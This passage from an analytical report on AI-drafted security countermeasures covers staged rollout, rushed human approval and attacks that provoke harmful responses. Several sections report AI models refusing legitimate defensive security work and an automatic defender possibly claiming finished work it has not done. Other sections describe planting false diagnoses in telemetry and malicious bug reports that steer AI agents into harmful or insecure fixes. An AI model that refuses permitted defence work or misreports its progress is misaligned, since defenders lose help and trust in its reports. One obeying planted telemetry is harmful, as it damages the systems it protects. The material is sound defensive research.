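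The programme also addressed delays in the emergency response. During the 2025 outages, Cloudflare's security controls kept some engineers from reaching the tools they needed, and some of those tools depended on the services that had failed. The company created backup access for 18 important services and rehearsed with more than 200 people in April 2026. It says the completed work would have prevented both outages. That seems plausible for repeats of the same mistakes, but there is little evidence yet about how the new process performs while an attack is causing damage.

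Microsoft has published figures on how much this kind of caution slows deployment. Its Azure Front Door service carries and filters traffic for many websites, much as Cloudflare does. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, report that customers' changes, including their own filter rules, used to reach the whole network in five to ten minutes. After two outages in October 2025, Microsoft slowed this to about 45 minutes. Microsoft's shared attack signatures go through several stages with a total wait of more than 12 hours. In the earlier example of a four-hour intrusion, a 45-minute rollout would take a quarter of the three hours left for checking and deployment.

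Microsoft planned to shorten the delay by adding a "Food Taster" to every server, a separate process that would carry no customer traffic and would load each new configuration first. The rest of the server would accept the configuration only if the Food Taster loaded it successfully. A configuration that crashed the Food Taster would therefore not harm customers, and the check would not require 99% of systems to wait for a canary.

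### Undoing a change

In the trade-off calculation, the harm from a bad change depends on how long its effects last. Rolling back to an earlier version ends those effects quickly only if it restores everything the change damaged.

| Incident | Time until engineers stopped or reversed the change | Time until service returned |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | Nearly 11 days for about 99% of sensors |
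| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 50 minutes | About 5 hours |

Reversing the December change at Cloudflare was enough because it had left nothing else to repair. In February, the faulty cleanup task withdrew about 1,100 address blocks before an engineer stopped it, and websites using those addresses became unreachable. Many customers could restore their addresses with a switch on Cloudflare's control panel. For about 300 blocks, the task had also deleted the settings that connected the addresses to Cloudflare's services, so engineers had to restore those settings themselves. The five hours in the table come from Tuber and Trumic's timeline, though they state the total duration as six hours and seven minutes.

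The task worked through the address blocks gradually and had reached about a quarter of them when it stopped. The slow pace limited the damage by giving people time to notice, but the process had no automatic stop. Cloudflare now plans to add a circuit breaker that halts changes when they remove too many addresses too quickly. A defender could put a similar limit on any countermeasure that deletes or disconnects things.

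Azure Front Door had a different rollback problem on 29 October 2025. The system kept a copy of the "last known good" configuration for emergencies and updated it whenever a staged deployment succeeded. A bad configuration completed every stage and replaced the good copy before the crashes started. Restarting the affected servers also meant reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about 4.5 hours. Microsoft has since made it easier to return to any earlier version. A defender should likewise keep the version from before the attack until the new one has run for much longer than the trial.

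Withdrawing a security countermeasure also exposes the flaw again, because the earlier version still contains it. Under Cloudflare's new rules for failures, software that cannot read a new configuration keeps using the old one, and if there is no usable old one, it may let traffic through with reduced protection. That is sensible for a faulty bot detector, but during an attack on the shop it would let the attacker back in. The shop's rollback should therefore restore the holding action, even though this would lock customers out again.

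### Harms that come after the trial

The bad configuration behind Azure's October crash passed its trial because the health checks, though accurate at the time, ran before the crash. A server loaded the configuration, reported success and went on serving traffic. A background task later crashed while trying to clear old data from memory. Microsoft now makes its servers finish this kind of work before they report success, and says it can detect a bad configuration within ten seconds at each stage.

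Other delayed effects take longer to appear because they build up. Suppose a patch leaks 0.1% of a server's memory every minute. After a ten-minute trial the server has lost 1%, which looks like normal variation, but after about 17 hours it has no memory left. The trend in memory use might reveal the leak early, if the trial records it.

Staged deployment can also miss a fault that only a particular input triggers. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, quotes Google's explanation of an outage in June 2025. Google had released new code region by region from 29 May, without trouble because the faulty part never ran. On 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields, which spread to every region within seconds. The code could not handle the blanks and crashed worldwide. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that Google thought it would have caught the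 fault earlier with a switch that enabled the new feature gradually.

Rare users cause a similar problem. If a canary contains a random 1% of customers, and a bug affects 100 customers with an unusual setup, there is a 37% chance that the canary includes none of them. With 300 such customers, the chance is about 5%. Even if the canary includes an affected customer, that customer might not trigger the bug during the trial. For example, the manufacturer that sends the shop a recall notice every two years would almost certainly not send one in those ten minutes.

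Companies can make this worse by choosing the canary for convenience. Starting with free customers, as Cloudflare does, limits the harm from a mistake, but those customers may not use the features that large companies pay for. A defender can include at least one system of each important type in the canary, and can send it artificial requests that imitate rare but important events, such as a fake recall notice in the shop's case.

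The usual statistics are least reliable when an attacker can choose when to act. If attacks on the canary stop, the filter may have worked, or the attacker may have noticed it and paused. An attacker who knows a second route to the flaw has good reason to wait until the defender finishes the trial and ends the holding action. The defender can't exclude this by extending the trial, because the 3/n rule is valid only if future attacks resemble those in the trial.

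Staging can also help the attacker, because a patch on the first 1% of systems may reveal where the flaw is while the other 99% still have it, as happened when engineers took apart the patched version of cPanel in one evening. A filter on the defender's own servers reveals less, because outsiders can only see which requests it blocks.

Defenders can attack the canary themselves, with the original exploit and as many variants as they can produce. This gives better evidence than waiting for the attacker, although it covers only the routes the defenders can think of. They can also keep the holding action ready for days after full deployment and keep watching for the kind of damage the attack caused, even if the filter detects nothing unusual.

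## Human approval within minutes

A canary can show whether a filter works on current traffic, but not whether the company should want it. Many companies will therefore ask a person to approve a countermeasure before it goes live. Suppose the online shop's AI drafts a filter at three in the morning, and the engineer on call has five minutes to accept or reject it. Premise 4, that the gate catches bad drafts, then depends on what the engineer can learn in that time about a change they did not write.

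### What a reviewer can judge quickly

| Question | What the engineer can do in five minutes |
|---|---|
| Purpose: does the filter address this attack? | Compare its stated aim with the alarm and the captured traffic |
| Scope: what does it touch? | Read a list of affected pages and systems, if software has produced one |
| Acceptable cost: is it worth losing these requests? | Decide from knowledge of the business |
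| Reversibility: can the shop undo it? | Confirm that someone has tested the withdrawal |
| Correctness: does it block every route to the flaw and nothing else? | Very little, unless the change is tiny |

The first four questions are mostly about the shop, which the engineer knows well. To judge correctness, the engineer has to read the software, which takes time. In 2006, SmartBear, which sold a code-review tool, published a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco. In 87% of the cases where reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average. At 400 lines an hour, the engineer could read about 33 lines in five minutes.

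Even a careful review can miss flaws. In 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws, and none found all seven.

A filter rule may be only a few lines long, and an engineer could read it in seconds without foreseeing that it would block a manufacturer's recall notice.

### Reviewers with more to read

Companies that write much of their code with AI already have more changes than people can review closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer completed with AI. By the end of the study, the company's developers were proposing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers,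 so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have read some of those changes carefully before approving them. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects.

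Reviewers can take AI-written code seriously when they feel responsible for it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a controlled trial in which some reviewers saw patches that an AI had written in response to their comments. These reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at the changes because they felt they had to check the AI's patches too. The extra time disappeared when the company hid the patches from reviewers by default.

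These studies cover ordinary working days, when a reviewer can leave a difficult change until the next day. An engineer reviewing a change during an attack cannot wait that long, but may have only that one to review.

### Permission prompts

Programmers who use AI agents already approve the agents' actions within seconds. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them.

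Anthropic paid for a study that tested whether 1,053 people would catch a dangerous command. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue".

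An automatic check that uses a separate AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the automatic check alone.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. An engineer who knows the shop is under attack and sees one draft instead of 50 would probably do better.

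Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, a much higher rate than for individual commands. A rejected plan is not necessarily bad, since the user may just prefer another approach. But the difference fits the idea that people engage more with questions of purpose and scope than with each command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

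### Following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues tested whether a deadline makes this bias worse. They asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. For half the images, a clock counted down from ten seconds.

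The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. But in 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), someone who had correctly judged without the AI whether the figure was above 25% followed it to a wrong answer. These cases were split evenly between assessments with and without the countdown. Their average error was larger with the countdown (28 percentage points compared with 19), though 19 cases in each group are too few to be sure of the difference. Bad advice misled people more than 7% of the time, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right.

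*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports one fairly direct experiment on security staff, in which 167 analysts sorted reported emails into malicious and harmless. Of these, 56 saw the verdicts of Microsoft's AI agent with short explanations, and 52 worked with no AI. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced some by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible explanations.

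| The agent's planted mistake | Analysts who saw the verdict and made the same mistake | Analysts without the AI who made the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a malicious email harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Calling a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |

The second difference could easily be due to chance, but the first is too large for that. Seeing a false reassurance made analysts much more likely to miss a real threat. Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that a company may as well close emails automatically when the agent calls them harmless, because analysts will usually agree with it.

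A drafted countermeasure normally comes with the AI's assurance that it is safe to deploy, so the result about false reassurance is probably the more relevant one. However, the analysts judged whole emails and did not have to work out what a change would do to a running system.

Studies of security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks, provide weaker evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes one centre where analysts reused an AI assistant's output in their closing reports more than 90% of the time. Uncritical staff could explain that, but so could good output, especially since most of the centre's cases were routine. The security staff in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked overreliance on AI as a greater concern than its tendency to make things up. That study proposes testing analysts with and without AI under time pressure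 as future work. An experiment in which analysts had to decide whether to approve drafted countermeasures before a deadline would be even more useful.

### The Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

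On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both people on board. Their system had marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The Tornado did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, most likely because its equipment had lost power.

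The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew little about other aircraft nearby. They had followed the rules, but the inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognising a missile were far too broad for the threat from Iraq.

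Commanders then added a second check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could track a target but not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* how this failed. Radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the units were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot. Hawley, an Army psychologist who led a later review of the crews' training and performance, says the officer either did not know which mode the units were in or forgot under pressure.

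Patriot was usually right, which made it easier to trust. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that Patriot had stopped eight of nine attacking missiles and probably the ninth. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, and Patriot wrongly fired on two of them. That is only about one in every 20,000 flights, but it meant that two of the system's 11 targets were friendly aircraft. The board criticised a largely automatic procedure in which operators learned to trust the software, and recommended giving operators more control.

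A security engineer can often withdraw a bad filter, whereas the Tornado crew had no second chance. The F-18 case applies more directly. An engineer might click "approve" believing the filter will go to a canary when it will actually go to every server, so the approval screen has to state exactly what will happen next.

### When a review is worth the wait

A reviewer who always agrees adds delay without protection, while one who investigates properly may miss the deadline. The choice between them depends on how often drafts are bad. Suppose a bad draft costs 500 units, as in the earlier staging example, where it did 20 units of damage a minute for 25 minutes. If p is the share of drafts that are bad and r the share of those that the reviewer catches, the review prevents an expected

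p × r × 500 units

of harm. If the attack does a units of damage a minute and the review takes t minutes, the wait costs a × t units. In the table, the quick reviewer catches as many bad drafts as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. The other figures are invented.

| Reviewer | Bad drafts caught | Time | Damage per minute above which the review costs more than it saves, if 5% of drafts are bad | The same, if 30% are bad |
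|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 1 minute | 0 | 0 |
| Looks briefly | 13.6% | 5 minutes | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Investigates | 80% | 60 minutes | 0.3 | 2.0 |

If the shop is offline and losing one unit a minute in sales, neither review is worthwhile when 5% of drafts are bad. When 30% are bad, both are worthwhile, but the hour-long investigation is much better because it saves 120 units at a cost of 60, while the quick look saves about 20 at a cost of 5. A strict automatic gate before the human review therefore makes the review less valuable, because fewer bad drafts are left to find.

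After the F-18 incident, the US Air Force required Patriot units to get specific authorisation from its controllers before firing, even in self-defence. Hawley says ballistic missile attacks often leave too little time for this, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fighting. No more missiles came during that war, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

### Improving a short review

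A fixed evidence sheet can save the engineer from searching for basic facts. TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, a column by a co-founder of the security company Mondoo, lists most of what the sheet should contain: the flaw, the affected systems, evidence that attackers can exploit the flaw on those systems, the exact commands, the likely disruption and how to undo the change. The shop would also want the results of the replay and the canary. A review of earlier research, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), found that analysts investigate more consistently when they are given an explicit structure.

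Software should fill in the sheet from test records where possible, because a well-written explanation from the AI may mislead the approver. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises studies in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made the answer easy to check. A list of the recorded requests that the filter would block is therefore more useful than a paragraph about why the filter is safe.

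Those studies also found that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Before opening the draft, the engineer could write down which pages an emergency filter is allowed to affect. *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that such techniques can make experienced analysts trust the AI too little. Its tool shows evidence for and against each explanation of an alert and recommends none of them.

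A second AI model could argue against the draft. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026), AI reviewers judged patches that all looked right, though some were wrong. One of Anthropic's Haiku models accepted 28 wrong patches at one setting, although it had identified the defect in 16 of those reviews. The reviewers also rejected 27 correct patches, and in 18 of those cases they identified a real defect that the official fix shared. Because the objections were often more useful than the verdicts, the shop's engineer should see the second model's objections, ideally each with a request that demonstrates the problem, and decide whether they matter. The second model should come from a different developer if possible, since two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things.

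Companies can also train reviewers on planted bad drafts, because people are poor at finding things they rarely encounter. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports deal with this by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images their screeners see. An engineer could practise on drafts that block refunds or never expire. If the engineer catches all of 20 planted drafts, the company can be 95% confident that the engineer misses fewer than about 14% of drafts like those. Real mistakes may be harder to spot, so the practice set needs some difficult ones. The company should not run these exercises during real attacks, because reviewing a planted draft would use up part of the five minutes.

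The last option is for the shop's managers to approve limits on harm in advance, such as the 0.1% cap on rejected requests. During an attack, the engineer would then review only the drafts that exceeded those limits, instead of approving every change. This uses human judgement where it is strongest and removes most of the time pressure.

However, people can approve limits as carelessly as they approve commands. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules nearly as permissive. The Patriot computer's criteria were also limits that people had set in advance, and they were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. Managers should therefore review their limits when the threat changes.

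### When nobody answers

The engineer may be asleep, or the attack may have cut off their access, so the company has to decide beforehand whether to treat no reply as approval or refusal. One of Patriot's two modes treats it as approval and the other as refusal. Anthropic chose refusal for certain unattended runs of Claude Code, in which the software denies any action that needs approval unless the user has already written a rule allowing it.

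Refusing the draft still leaves a choice between doing nothing and keeping a holding action in place. The company could instead deploy the draft with an expiry time. Let h be the cost per minute of the holding action, and let b be the damage per minute from a bad draft. If the holding action and a good draft both stop the attack completely, the expected cost of each minute of silence is

- a for doing nothing
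- h for keeping the holding action
- p × b for deploying the draft.

With the shop's figures, the shop loses one unit a minute by staying offline. Deploying a draft that has a 5% chance of doing 20 units of damage a minute also loses one unit a minute on average. If automatic checks reduce that chance to 1%, the average loss falls to 0.2 units a minute. But a bad filter that runs for 30 minutes does 600 units of damage, compared with a certain loss of 30 from staying offline, and a small shop might not survive the larger loss.

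| Default | When it is the safest choice | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The alarm is probably false, or the attack is slow and its effects are reversible, while any response could do serious harm | The alarm is real and the harm becomes permanent |
| Keep the holding action | The attack could do irreversible harm, and the organisation can manage without the service for a while | The interruption lasts much longer than expected |
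| Deploy with an expiry | Stopping the service is itself dangerous, and the draft is reversible, within approved limits and has passed automatic checks | The draft does lasting damage before it expires |

For the online shop, the holding action is usually the best default because lost sales are easier to recover from than stolen customer data. Taking an ambulance dispatch system offline, however, could lead to deaths within minutes, so its operators might reasonably deploy a checked filter for 15 minutes while they call a second and then a third person.

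An expired filter should be replaced by the holding action, so the organisation still has to plan for an alarm that nobody responds to for hours. In the Dutch case, 19 hours passed between the alarm and the response. A 30-minute filter followed by disconnection would have left the helpdesk offline for the remaining 18 and a half hours. A volunteer organisation can probably tolerate that, but a dispatch service would need someone on duty all night.

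## Attacks that provoke a harmful response

In an induced autoimmune attack, the attacker tries to make the defender's own response damage the system it protects. For example, if an ambulance dispatch system disconnects itself whenever it appears to be under attack, an attacker who wants it offline only has to create that appearance. Premise 5 is that attackers cannot turn a defence against its owner in this way.

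A simple version of this attack exploits account lockouts. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, to stop people from guessing. Anyone who knows a customer's username can therefore lock that customer out by entering wrong passwords.

A false alarm can do the same damage by accident. *SecODD* (2026), a paper on when automatic defences should act, describes an AI that detects a server renaming files in bulk, a typical sign of ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment). The AI cuts the server off from the network, but staff were moving the files as planned, and customers lose a service unnecessarily. A company can measure how often such accidents happen and plan for them, whereas an attacker can trigger the same response repeatedly and choose the worst moment to do it.

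An attacker who takes over the defence, for instance by stealing the password for sending out patches, can make it do anything. In an induced autoimmune attack, by contrast, the defence still works as its designers intended but responds to misleading evidence. Passwords and encryption give little protection against this because the evidence arrives through the normal channels.

### When a response is worth its cost

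Let q be the probability that an attack is real, V the loss that a response would avoid if it is, and H the response's cost to legitimate users. The defender should respond when

q × V > H,

or, equivalently, when q is greater than H/V. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) states the same principle informally: "The gain should outweigh the pain".

Suppose the online shop goes offline for an hour at every alarm and loses 60 units in sales each time. A real attack would cost it 1,000 units, so going offline is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above 6%. The shop suffers one real attack per 1,000 hours on average. The alarm catches 90% of attacks and sounds by mistake about once per 1,000 hours. An attacker then starts triggering false alarms with harmless traffic that looks suspicious. The table gives averages per 1,000 hours.

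| Faked alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Cost of going offline at every alarm | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 114 units | 900 units |
| 10 | 7.6% | 714 units | 900 units |
| 20 | 4.1% | 1,314 units | 900 units |

With ten faked alarms, the shop should still go offline each time, but the attacker has made it lose an extra 600 units just by sending some junk traffic. Above about 13 faked alarms, the shop would do better to ignore the alarm, which leaves it open to the real attack. Operators who don't know about the faking will still believe that an alarm is 47% likely to be real, and will keep taking the shop offline.

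### ClearView's test

ClearView, the system that patched Firefox automatically, faced a test of this kind in 2008. According to Perkins and colleagues, attackers from the company Sparta tried to make ClearView apply a patch in response to a harmless web page. They also tried to exploit a real flaw so that the resulting patch would change how Firefox handled harmless pages. Even a slight difference in how a page looked or worked would have counted as a success for the attackers.

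Sparta failed at both, although its engineers knew the source code and had kept their 57 test pages secret from ClearView's developers. The pages looked and worked the same even with all the successful patches installed together.

ClearView was difficult to provoke because it responded only after one of its monitors detected a failure, which a harmless page does not normally cause. Its patches also took effect only when the program broke the same rule it had broken during the attack. An attacker therefore needed both a real flaw and legitimate pages that made the program break that rule.

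By the 3/n rule, finding no problems on 57 pages is consistent with problems on up to about 5% of similar pages. Some patches could have changed how a legitimate page behaved if it needed a function call absent from the twelve pages ClearView had learned from, though the attackers did not find such a page.

The exercise also left out malicious insiders. ClearView protected a group of computers that shared information about attacks, and none was compromised at the start. Perkins and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious member could send false information and cause an inappropriate patch. They suggest reproducing the error on trusted computers and testing the patch there before sending it to the others.

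### Poisoned worm signatures

ClearView's good result contrasts with work on worms from the same decade. Researchers had built systems that collected suspicious network traffic, looked for byte strings the samples shared, and used those strings as signatures, blocking all traffic that contained them. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an attacker could make such a system produce signatures that matched normal traffic, so that it blocked the users it was supposed to protect.

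Chung and Mok (2007), in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, argued that testing each new signature against a recording of normal traffic does not solve the problem. They devised two attacks that got past such a test and tried them on two signature generators, Polygraph and Hamsa. They estimated that the resulting signatures would have blocked between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

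A recording can miss rare requests, such as the shop's recall notice, and it cannot contain requests that did not exist when it was made. A filter might happen never to affect these missing requests, but an attacker can look for them and shape the attack so that the filter blocks them.

### Misleading an AI that reads logs and reports

AI systems that run computer operations rely on telemetry, the logs and measurements a system produces about itself. Some of this text comes from outsiders, because servers often record the request that caused an error. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed that an outsider with no special access could plant a false diagnosis and a harmful fix in the telemetry. The AI recommended that fix in 90% of 180 trials.

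GPT-4o recommended the harmful fix in 96% of its trials and GPT-4.1 in 84%. Both models tested are old by late 2026, so current ones may resist better. In a smaller test, Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false diagnosis with direct commands to the AI, and none worked. The AI usually ignored the commands or recognised them as hostile, whereas a wrong diagnosis looked like ordinary troubleshooting.

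The AI often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details about the system, such as the exact version of its web server. An engineer with five minutes to review the fix would see these details, which the attacker had never known, and might trust the rest of the diagnosis.

A patch-writing AI can be easy to mislead through bug reports. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) describes a test in which a repair agent received 51 malicious reports, and 46 of its patches did what the attacker wanted. Some of these patches only wasted computing time or reviewers' effort, but 13 of the 14 reports in one group led the agent to bring back security flaws that developers had already fixed.

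Checking that the patch fixes the reported bug does not reveal the deception. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), malicious reports steered several models towards insecure code, but the models still fixed the reported bug about as often as with honest reports. On one set of bugs, GPT-5-Mini's fix rate rose from 55% with honest reports to between 62% and 65% with malicious ones, perhaps because the malicious reports gave more explicit instructions.

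Premise 5 is therefore false if it means that nobody can provoke a harmful response. A weaker premise, that provoking such a response is difficult and does limited damage, may still be true.

### Reproducing the reported attack

Defenders can refuse to act on a report until they have reproduced the attack on a computer they trust, as Vigilante did with its self-certifying alerts. A made-up report would fail this check.

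A successful reproduction raises q almost to 1, but H can still be large. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) found that attackers could mislead a signature generator by adding irrelevant material to their attacks, even if every sample it received was a real attack.

If the generator includes the irrelevant material in its signature, later copies of the worm can escape by leaving it out. In one example, Polygraph could have stopped a worm after it infected 0.5% of vulnerable machines, but this trick let the worm infect 33%. Attackers can also fill their samples with ordinary content, so the generator cannot block most attacks without also blocking many legitimate messages.

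The shop could make a similar mistake. Suppose every attack request it captures also contains a discount code. The AI might conclude that the codes are part of the attack and draft a filter that rejects every request containing one. When the operators replay the attack, they confirm that it is real and that the filter stops it. But the filter also stops customers from ordering with discount codes.

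Replaying the attack without a discount code would expose the mistake, because the attack would still work. Newsome and colleagues similarly recommend analysing what each part of an attack does instead of treating the samples as collections of bytes. Vigilante's filters come closer to this because they follow the vulnerable program's own tests. Such analysis takes longer than a simple replay, so it adds to the verification latency.

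A response can do serious harm even when the diagnosis is right, as when Talos had to disable a function central to the program. An attacker who knows several flaws can exploit the one whose countermeasure will hurt customers most. The operators would have to weigh the harm from the countermeasure against the harm from the attack, even though they know the attack is real.

### Evidence the attacker cannot write

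*SecODD* recommends waiting for two independent signs of ransomware before isolating a server. If each sign appears by mistake in 1% of hours, and the mistakes are unrelated, both appear by mistake in only 0.01% of hours. But an attacker who can produce both signs with one action can trigger the isolation at will. Two logs that record the same hostile request should therefore count as one sign.

The shop's operators could compare its logs with the payment company's records, which an outsider probably cannot alter. They could also monitor what the program does in memory, as ClearView did. A calendar of planned work would have prevented the mistake with the file migration. None of these sources is completely safe from an intruder who already controls the network.

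Pasquini and colleagues propose removing outsiders' text from telemetry before the AI reads it. In their tests, this blocked the attacks without making the AI noticeably worse at its job, because it could diagnose ordinary faults without that text. The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also describes this defence as effective.

It would be harder to use when drafting a web filter, because the hostile requests are the main evidence of what to block. As a compromise, a simple program could examine the requests in a sandbox and give the AI only certain facts, such as the length of each field. The AI could then miss an attack that depends on something the program does not report.

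A gate gives some protection against bad evidence, but its measured error rate can be misleading. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that adding a gate cannot increase the rate of disruptive responses to harmless activity under normal conditions. The reason is that the gate can only block responses, never start them. An attacker can change those conditions. Let r be the normal rate of such responses, and let d be the most by which the attacker can change the probability of any pattern in the telemetry. The new rate can be as high as

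r + d.

If r is 0.1% and d is 10 percentage points, the rate could rise to 10.1%. Tests on normal traffic measure only r. To estimate d, the defender has to work out how much of the telemetry an outsider can influence.

### Limiting the damage

Limits on the AI's response protect the defender even when the evidence is false. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a system that allows its AI only a fixed list of audited actions, partly because attackers write some of the logs that the AI reads. This restricts the AI to choosing from a playbook, so it loses the ability to draft new countermeasures. A defender could keep some of that ability by fixing the kinds of action and letting the AI fill in the details, such as which requests a filter rejects.

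Some parts of a network are too important for an automatic response to disable. *BlueSTAR* (2026) gives the example of the main administrator account. Many services depend on its password, and staff need the account to repair the network after an attack. If an attacker made this account look compromised and an AI disabled it, the AI could do more harm than most intruders. *BlueSTAR* concludes that the AI should recognise such cases and hand them to a person.

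Defenders also need to find out what each action affects, because side effects may be hard to guess. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports on AI defenders in a practice network. Blocking a machine from contacting other parts of the network also stopped it from sending security alerts, so the defenders could no longer see what was happening on it. An attacker who noticed this effect could use it to hide, though nobody had tricked the defenders in this case.

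The shop could also limit how much faked alarms can cost it by capping the cost of its automatic responses, for example at 120 units a day, which allows two hours offline. An attacker might use up the allowance in the morning and launch the real attack in the afternoon, so the system should call an engineer when the allowance runs out. The engineer can still take the shop offline.

If a countermeasure is withdrawn automatically, an attacker has to keep producing false evidence to prolong the harm, and each repetition gives the defender another chance to notice. A time limit is the safest trigger for withdrawal because an attacker cannot influence the clock, whereas they can reach a cap on rejected requests by sending junk requests.

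### Exploiting a cautious defender

Most of these precautions make a defender slower or less willing to respond, and an attacker can exploit that too. *SecODD* recommends suspending the AI's authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of critical system. This is sensible when the alarms are accidental, but an attacker could cause several on purpose, wait for the company to suspend the AI, and then begin the real attack.

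Attackers can also try to prevent a response. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studies log entries written to make an AI analyst label an attack harmless or recommend doing nothing. This can be dangerous even when the AI cannot act on its own, because its summary may falsely reassure the person who can act, as happened to the analysts in Bono's experiment.

*BlueSTAR* points out that by the time a defender is surest of what is happening, the attacker has already moved on. Acting earlier means relying on weaker evidence and sometimes disrupting legitimate work. If the early response succeeds, it can look like a needless interruption because nobody sees the attack it prevented.

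An AI may also refuse to help defend a system because the work resembles an attack. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender studying malicious commands from an attacker using them. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

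*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. After a refusal, a person can rephrase the request, but an automatic defender may fail or report that it has finished the job when it hasn't. The paper's results suggest that telling the model the work is authorised can make refusals more likely. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an attack.

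Demanding stronger evidence protects against faked alarms but gives real attackers more time. Making the response less harmful helps with both problems, because it lowers H and therefore the probability at which the defender should act. Suppose the shop could stay open during an alarm and hold only unusual orders for an hour, losing 6 units instead of 60. If this stopped real attacks just as well, the shop should respond whenever an attack was more than 0.6% likely. With 20 faked alarms per 1,000 hours, the shop would lose 131 units by responding to every alarm, instead of 1,314. The attacker would have to fake about 148 alarms, instead of 13, before the shop would be better off ignoring them.

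## Does a check keep the AI's authority limited?

Limits on a response protect the shop only if the AI cannot act outside them. The AI's authority at any moment is the set of actions that can take effect without further permission. Let U be the set of actions its passwords and access rights allow, P the responses in the playbook, and G the drafts the gate would approve.

| Grant | Actions that can take effect | Example in the online shop |
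|---|---|---|
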